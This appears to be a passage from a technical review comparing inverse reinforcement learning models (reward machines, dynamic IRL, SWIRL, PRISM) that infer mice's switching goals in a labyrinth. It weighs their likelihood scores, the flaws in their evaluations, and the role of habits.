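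*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, in which the probability of a switch also depends on the mouse's location. Ke and colleagues reason that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. The reward can also depend on the last few places the mouse visited. Two places are enough to show which direction the mouse came from, so the model can represent the habit of walking forward. Using two places requires $127^2 = 16{,}129$ states.

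*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the switching probabilities with a small recurrent network that maps the history to a probability for each intention.

| Model | What is hidden | What changes the goal | How it expresses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward machine | the current node | an event | a list of machines that fit |
| dynamic IRL | the weights of the goal maps | time | 95% intervals for the weights |
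| multi-intention inverse Q-learning | the current intention | chance | the probability of each intention at each step |
| SWIRL | the current mode | chance, depending on location | the probability of each mode at each step |
| PRISM | the current intention | the history, through a network | the probability of each intention at each step |

None of these is a posterior over possible goals. A model may assign probability 0.9 to the mouse being thirsty at step five, but it computes that probability from a single, fixed estimate of what a thirsty mouse wants. Dynamic IRL also holds the goal maps fixed when computing its intervals. Zhu and colleagues used BIC to choose the number of intentions and to compare their method with dynamic IRL. They could also have converted differences in BIC into approximate posterior odds between different numbers of intentions, but did not.

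### What the held-out scores show

On held-out recordings, dynamic IRL predicted the mice's moves far better than models with a fixed reward, and Zhu and colleagues' method did better still. They take this as evidence that goals switch suddenly. However, in their simulated gridworld, their method beat dynamic IRL even with a single intention, when goals can't switch, so part of its advantage comes from how it fits each reward.

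Sheng and colleagues used a larger set of 238 recordings with 500 steps each. PRISM with three intentions had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per held-out step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. The score kept rising with the number of intentions:

| Intentions in PRISM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood per step | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

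Unless the evaluation hid the current action, PRISM's lead over SWIRL is not a fair comparison of predictions, because PRISM's network, as Sheng and colleagues describe it, reads the mouse's action at a step before it assigns the intention for that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that favours left with probability 0.9 and another that favours right with probability 0.9. No prediction made before the move can score better than $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ on average. A network that reads the move first can pick the matching intention every time and score $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$. More intentions give it more ways to do this.

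### Switching by chance or on an event

SWIRL's switching rule includes two of the other models as special cases. If the switching probabilities don't depend on location, the modes switch as Zhu and colleagues assume. If every probability is 0 or 1 and places with the same label have the same probabilities, the modes switch like the nodes of a reward machine. With two modes, SWIRL's rule has 254 free probabilities, while the machine's table has six entries. A Bayesian learner could compare all three on the same recordings, and would favor the simpler rules if they fitted nearly as well.

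To see how strong the evidence could be, suppose a mouse's moves reveal its goal perfectly. It seeks water for six steps, reaches the port and changes its goal on the next step. A machine that switches at the port gives this sequence probability 1. If the mouse instead switches by chance with probability $p$ per step, the sequence has probability $(1-p)^6 p$, which peaks at 0.057 when $p = 1/7$. Each such recording would provide 2.9 nats of evidence for the machine. Real moves reveal the goal less clearly, so the true figure is lower.

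A clock that switches after six steps would do as well as the machine here. Visits in which the mouse reaches the port late can distinguish the two, because the clock predicts that the mouse gives up on the water before it arrives. The clustering probably removed many of these visits.

The port's 90-second pause allows an even better test. Late in the night, the mice made many direct trips to the port while it was shut off. If arriving at the port changes the goal, the mice should behave the same after a dry visit as after a drink. If drinking changes it, they should keep seeking water after a dry visit. If the goal changes by chance, neither event should affect it. Rosenberg and colleagues have already recorded such visits, but a learner would need separate labels for "drink" and "dry port", which the single label "water" merges.

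The mice left the maze at a roughly constant rate throughout a visit, as a fixed switching probability would predict. But the rate at which they went back in was highest just after they returned to the cage, and fell by a factor of four over the next minute. Neither a single "at home" mode with a fixed switching probability nor a two-node machine can produce this decline.

More complicated switching can be hard to detect from likelihoods alone. In a simulated test by Sheng and colleagues, an agent became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. Zhu and colleagues' method doesn't track how many barriers the agent has hit, but after 1,024 recordings its held-out likelihood was close to PRISM's.

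The models also differ in how far ahead they assume the mouse plans. A mouse that follows a reward machine takes into account what it will want after drinking, whereas the hidden-mode models and dynamic IRL compute its values as if its current goal would last forever. The difference would hardly show in this maze, because a tree has only one direct route between any two places. In a maze with loops, a mouse that plans ahead might take a slightly longer route to the water if that shortened the way home. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) have since built a labyrinth they can rearrange, which would suit such a test. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, they report that their mice solved a complex route within a few rewards and generalised to similar problems.

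### What a poor fit means

Carelessness in the mice, which would mean a low rationality coefficient α, does not by itself explain the poor fit. Behaviour depends on the product of α and the reward, and Shehab and colleagues let the rewards take any scale. Their fit therefore already covers every constant α, and changing α would not bring the distance below 2.66. The problem must lie in the machine, the labels, the sparse estimates or the assumption that mice are Boltzmann-rational.

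When a model predicts nearly random moves, the cause is harder to identify. Suppose that after a drink, a mouse chooses the way home at 60% of junctions and each of the two other exits at 20%. A mouse with α = 1 would choose this way if it valued the way home 1.1 more than each alternative, and so would a mouse with α = 10 that valued it only 0.11 more. The mouse could also be pursuing something the model leaves out, such as unexplored corridors.

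A goal that the experimenters control helps narrow this down. Late in the night, about 75% of the mice's walks from the entrance to the water port were perfect. A perfect walk takes six correct choices, each among three options, so the mice chose correctly about 95% of the time. The odds of the right exit over a particular wrong one were about 41 to 1. Shehab and colleagues raised small probabilities to 0.05, which limited these odds to 20 to 1, so their model mouse is less reliable than the real ones. Since the real mice are this reliable on the way to water, they are probably not just careless when they explore.

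Habits explain much of the exploration without assuming any reward. Rosenberg et al. predicted an exploring mouse's next move from its current location and about three earlier ones, which reduced the uncertainty at a junction from 1.58 bits to 1.24. Four simple turning habits accounted for about 87% of the efficiency with which mice searched the maze. Thirsty and non-thirsty mice searched equally efficiently. A reward model should predict exploration better than these habits do before anyone treats "explore" as a goal. Ashwood et al., Zhu et al. and Sheng et al. compared their models with other reward models or random moves, but not with a model of habits.

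A reward machine is also poorly suited to some natural rewards for exploring. If a mouse enjoys reaching each dead end for the first time, the machine needs $2^{64}$ nodes to track which of the 64 dead ends the mouse has already visited.

A likelihood could include the habits directly. Let $h(a \mid s, s')$ be the probability that a mouse without a water goal takes action $a$ at place $s$ after arriving from $s'$. A mouse in node $u$ of a reward machine could then follow

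$$P(a \mid s, s', u) \propto h(a \mid s, s')\, e^{\alpha Q(s,u,a)}.$$

When the $Q$-values are equal, this mouse follows its habits, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann model would have it move at random. One could estimate $h$ from the ten mice with free access to water. One of them barely entered the maze, but the other nine had turning habits nearly identical to those of the thirsty mice. With $h$ estimated this way, the inferred rewards would only have to explain how thirst changes the mice's behavior.
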